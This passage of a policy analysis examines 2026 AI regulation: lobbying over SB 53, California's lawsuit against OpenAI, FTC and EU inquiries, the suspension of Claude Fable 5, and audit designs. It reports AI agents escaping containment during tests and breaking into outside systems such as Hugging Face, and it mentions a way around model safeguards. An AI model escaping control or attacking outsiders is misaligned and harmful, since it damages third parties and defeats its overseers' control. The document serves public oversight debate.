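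The evidence better fits a second kind of capture, in which a company helps to pass a rule it can easily meet and can later argue that the problem is solved, and so avoid a stricter one. Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would formalise what it and many rivals already did. In the 2024 interviews, too, the experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave regulation absent, weak or focused on the wrong goals.

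Anthropic also argued that without a common rule, companies would face growing pressure to cut back their safety work to compete. The race models support this argument. A careful company and a company seeking protection from competitors might both want such a law, but they would differ over whether it should cover their own most awkward problems, such as their internal models, and whether it should get stricter as they grow.

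### Telling principle from self-interest

Someone with a selfish motive can still raise a good objection, so it makes sense to judge the objection before the motive. In 2025, three business groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. They complained that the bill ignored small developers of dangerous models, a gap the governor's experts had also warned about. The point was reasonable, though covering startups would have given the bill many new opponents. The groups also wanted 60 days to correct any violation before a penalty applied. That seems fair for a misfiled form, but it would also let a company launch a model without its required safety report and publish the report two months later. A principled version would have limited the grace period to clerical errors.

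A company's motive for supporting a rule is easier to judge when the rule would burden the company. OpenAI endorsed two California bills on outside assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Both had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed them the same day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. The endorsement was welcome, but OpenAI gave up very little by making it. The month before, OpenAI had asked California to toughen SB 53, including by requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. That rule would bind OpenAI more than almost any other developer, given how many organisations it later had to notify.

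OpenAI does less well on consistency. Lehane wrote in September that the company "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI opposed, and Brockman helped fund the campaign against the RAISE Act's author. Brockman gave his own money, and a company can change its mind, but an honest account of the change would mention the earlier position. Lehane did say that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the other bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had lobbied against some of them.

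### Resistance after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's turn towards regulation began before the attack on Hugging Face. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that by May the company was backing mandatory audits in Illinois, which pleasantly surprised Calvin, one of its regular critics. The failure of preemption in Washington had given OpenAI a practical reason to work with the states.

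The crisis seems to have pushed it much further toward supporting regulation. In August it asked for a stricter SB 53, and in September it demanded binding national rules and said safety should take priority over faster progress. Amodei called for pacing the same month. Publicly opposing oversight had become awkward for companies whose models had attacked outsiders, and for two of them it would also have alarmed investors before a share offering.

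The midterm elections made opposing AI rules riskier for politicians. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won both houses of Congress, although Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. He expects companies to tone down their opposition further, partly because they may face a Democratic president after 2028. Federal preemption of state AI laws now looks much less likely, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

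Companies' open resistance has therefore weakened, but they still try to influence the rules. They spent record amounts on lobbying in the same quarter that they called for regulation, then signed the Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. Leading the Future plans to campaign again in 2028. The shift from blocking laws to shaping them still helps anyone who wants audits, because a weak law can be amended later. The risk is that arguments over scope, access and publication attract far less attention than an argument over whether to have a law at all.

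The White House is now the larger obstacle because the president can veto any bill. After the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor" of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats, so they would still need four Republican votes. Opponents can stop most bills with either 41 senators or a veto, so Leading the Future can achieve much of what it wants without winning over the public.

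## Enforcement so far and the design of stronger audits

While Congress debates new rules, officials have begun to use their existing powers. In an investigation, an authority is only asking questions. In a complaint, it sets out what it believes it can prove. An order can bind a company before anyone has shown that the company broke a rule. Only a judgment settles whether it did, and by early December 2026 none of the actions below had led to a judgment against a developer.

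| Authority | Action in 2026 | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Sued OpenAI on 16 November | Allegations |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation |
| European Commission | Sent both companies requests for information | Preliminary inquiry |
| US Commerce Department | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models on 12 June | Order, lifted on 30 June |

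### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation after the attack on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He later filed a lawsuit. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

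Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri's reported response disputes the accusation in general terms but doesn't specify which records OpenAI handed over.

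Pusateri also complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has found. TheWrap reported that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic too, but he has sued only OpenAI. The lawsuit relies on a count of incidents that OpenAI supplied, which may give other developers another reason not to search their own records.

Bonta bases the case on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. SB 53 would probably have been a weaker basis, because it imposes no general duty to keep an experiment contained. The general laws also let Bonta ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

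Under the deception claim, a developer that had promised less about its containment would be harder to sue, just as a vague framework is harder to violate. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself. For that claim, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a developer has to switch off some safeguards to learn what a model can do. Bonta's best reply may be that OpenAI could have learned the same things with the monitoring it added in August.

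He is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, they would pay $400,000 in total, or about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. If it counted one violation for each customer who saw a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. A company can't plan around a fine that varies this much with how the court counts. An order to change its testing would affect OpenAI's behaviour more predictably.

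### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An anonymous source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, would look for unfair or deceptive practices, and wanted testimony from top executives. Like Bonta, the FTC is applying consumer law because Congress has given it no AI safety law to enforce.

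*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that studied the July attack. Evaluators influence what the public believes about a model, so it is fair to ask about their ties to developers. But METR is a non-profit in a field with few qualified organisations, and the FTC's chair had already called the companies' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors. If evaluators expect a federal investigation whenever their work attracts attention, fewer may want to do that work.

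In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission itself says only that it is assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

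Formal proceedings could end in a fine of up to 3% of annual sales, if the AI Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during internal tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Act may apply to only part of OpenAI's case, because one of the two models in the July attack was a research prototype and the other was a commercial product. If the exemption covers all internal testing, even a very large fine would not deter carelessness in those tests, where most of the year's known incidents happened.

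### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department moved much faster. On the afternoon of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government had heard of a way around the models' safeguards.

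The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's legal basis as export law, including a rule against sales that might help foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had published advice that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

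On 26 June, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

The outage lasted about two and a half weeks, nearly as long as the three-week audit delay imagined earlier, and Anthropic had little warning. It is the clearest proof so far that the US government can take a frontier model off the market. But other companies can learn to behave better from a penalty only if they know what prompted it. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and common to other models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government had targeted the company after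 their dispute over military contracts. The lesson other developers could draw was to consult officials first. On 26 June, one of them announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and would initially release them to a small group whose members it had disclosed to officials.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

If an auditor had tested Anthropic's safeguards against a published standard, the Commerce Department and the company would at least have had the same evidence to argue over. Brundage and colleagues base their proposed AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) on the idea that how much an audit can prove depends on access. The last column of the table below applies each level to a hypothetical question, whether anyone warned managers about a dangerous test.

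| Level | Access | Conclusion it permits | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited time with a particular system, and mostly information the company provides | The company's claims fit what it chose to show | "We were shown no warning" |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the organisation as well as the model | The claims hold up, unless someone hid or altered records | "We found no warning in the files we picked or from the staff we interviewed" |
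| AAL-3 | Broad and lasting access, so that auditors can check most important facts themselves | A serious problem is unlikely, though a well-organised deception could still succeed | "We searched all the messages and found no warning" |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | The company is not hiding anything serious | "There was no warning, and nobody deleted one" |

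Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. METR and Redwood's review of the July attack had features of both levels, because the researchers saw internal records but only for the week OpenAI chose. Illinois gives auditors a right to all "reasonably necessary" materials, which could support an AAL-2 audit if they insist on it.

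Higher levels mainly raise the probability of detection, which deters little without a meaningful penalty. In the earlier example, a company gains $340 million by skipping a safety step and risks a $2.04 billion fine in the EU. Suppose an AAL-1 audit would catch it 10% of the time and an AAL-2 audit 30% of the time. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would raise the expected fine from $204 million to $612 million, making it more profitable to comply. With a $1 million state fine, the same move would add only $200,000 to the expected fine.

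AAL-4 could also change the rival's advantage. Brundage and colleagues intend it to be strong enough for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. If anyone could build such an audit, it could promptly warn firms when a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, pacing depends on that prompt warning.

### What an internal audit team can add

Internal auditors avoid some of the access problem because they already work for the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that developers should copy an arrangement common in other large companies, where internal auditors check whether risk controls work and report directly to the board, so executives can't filter bad news about themselves. The White House Accord promises a similar arrangement.

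An internal team can examine a training run while it is under way, without waiting for a contract. It also knows which records exist, and could have asked in June why staff had let a suspicious test continue. Schuett suggested that the team could take reports from whistleblowers. In California, SB 53 might then protect safety staff who reported to it.

Internal auditors can't replace outside ones, however, because the company can dismiss them and the public has no reason to believe a favourable report it can't check. Even Boeing's in-house checkers, who had official duties, often reported potential undue pressure. If AI companies pay internal auditors partly in shares, the auditors' savings will also depend on launches going well. A board could pay them in cash and require its own consent before anyone dismisses them. It could also give every internal audit report to the external auditor,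 who would check whether managers had fixed the problems and would have evidence against any who had ignored them.

### Three proposals in Congress

Internal and external auditors can report a danger, but neither can stop a release if executives and directors overrule them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would give the federal government the power to stop a release. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December.

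| Proposal | Evaluation and auditing | Power over release | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government may block a dangerous model | None of the SAFE AI Act's limits on speed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations | Developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval is the default requirement |
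| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government may block a dangerous model | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas a power only to block would let the model go on sale unless they objected in time. Requiring approval removes most of the gain from skipping a check, since an unchecked model couldn't earn anything, and it gives the developer a reason to hand over records quickly. It also makes slow reviews very expensive. If six developers each submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, officials would have to run about two reviews at a time to keep up.

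The FRONTIER Act has no binding standards, so officials would have more room to judge a new kind of danger. Developers would also be less certain of what they have to do, which was the problem with the Fable 5 order.

Approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing that problem. Under it, evaluators inside the company might have seen the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI would have owed compensation for the damage its agents did. A limit on capability growth would reduce the rival's advantage, much like the common rule on speed in Gan's model. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be September 2028 even if Congress passed it in March 2027.

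### Which payoff each design changes

| Feature | Payoff it mainly changes | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks | Auditor's interest and detection | Tried together on factories in Gujarat; only proposed for AI |
| Government inspection of audit firms | Auditor's interest | Tried in financial auditing |
| Outside evaluators inside a company | Detection | OpenAI's pilots agreed in November 2026; government version proposed |
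| Internal audit team reporting to the board | Detection before launch | Common in other industries; promised by AI companies for December 2026 |
| Mandatory annual audit | Detection | Enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028 |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits | Detection and, at AAL-4, the rival's advantage | Proposed; not yet feasible |
| Emergency suspension | Penalty and delay | Used on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a published standard |
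| Approval before release | Delay, and the gain from skipping a check | Used for aircraft; proposed for AI |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | Penalty | Proposed at federal level |
| Common limit on capability growth | Rival's advantage | Proposed |

If developers need approval before they launch, an honest developer may wait longer than it does today, but one that withholds its records will wait even longer. Under voluntary testing, a developer that withholds its records can launch first.

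### Objections to stronger audits

For the largest companies, cost is the easiest objection to answer. If a thorough audit took 20 people a year at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million, which Anthropic earned in under an hour and a half in the third quarter. For smaller companies just above the revenue threshold, a government could phase in the deeper levels of auditing as their revenue grows. Delay usually costs a company far more than the audit fee, but auditors can do much of their work while engineers continue theirs. Supporters of mandatory approval can't rely on that reply, because they want some launches to wait.

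The shortage of auditors is a harder problem. Apollo Research has assigned six people for four months to a single question at OpenAI, which is two years of work for one person. Five such questions at each of six developers would take 60 people a year. Governments could reduce the need for specialists by dividing the work. An ordinary audit firm can check whether a test took place on the stated date and who received the result, while AI experts judge whether the test was any good. But if the law suddenly requires many audits, new firms may compete for customers by being lenient. This risk is a good reason to phase in the requirement and have the government inspect the auditors.

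Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, and the risk grows with deeper access. An AAL-1 auditor may hold little worth stealing, while a continuous connection to a developer's systems would give thieves another way in. Supervised reading on the company's premises protects documents fairly well, but it doesn't solve the problem for continuous monitoring. The security of the monitoring system should be one of the tests that AAL-3 and AAL-4 must pass before anyone requires them.

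A clean report may also reassure people more than it should. Suppose one launch in five has a serious hidden fault and an audit finds 30% of such faults, without false alarms. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 15%. If the audit finds 90%, the chance falls to 2.4%. Both auditors might report "no serious problems found", so an auditor should also state the assurance level, what the company refused to show and which questions the audit left out. Officials who relaxed other checks because of the weaker audit could easily see more launches with serious faults than they had without an audit.

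A government can require foreign developers to be audited as a condition of selling in its market. OpenAI and Anthropic are foreign developers to the EU, and the European Commission's inquiries will test how much it can make them disclose. Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings could worsen tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

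The power to deny market access gives a government little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, or one that builds a dangerous model and never sells it. Only an agreement between governments could cover those cases, and it would need inspectors whom both sides trusted.
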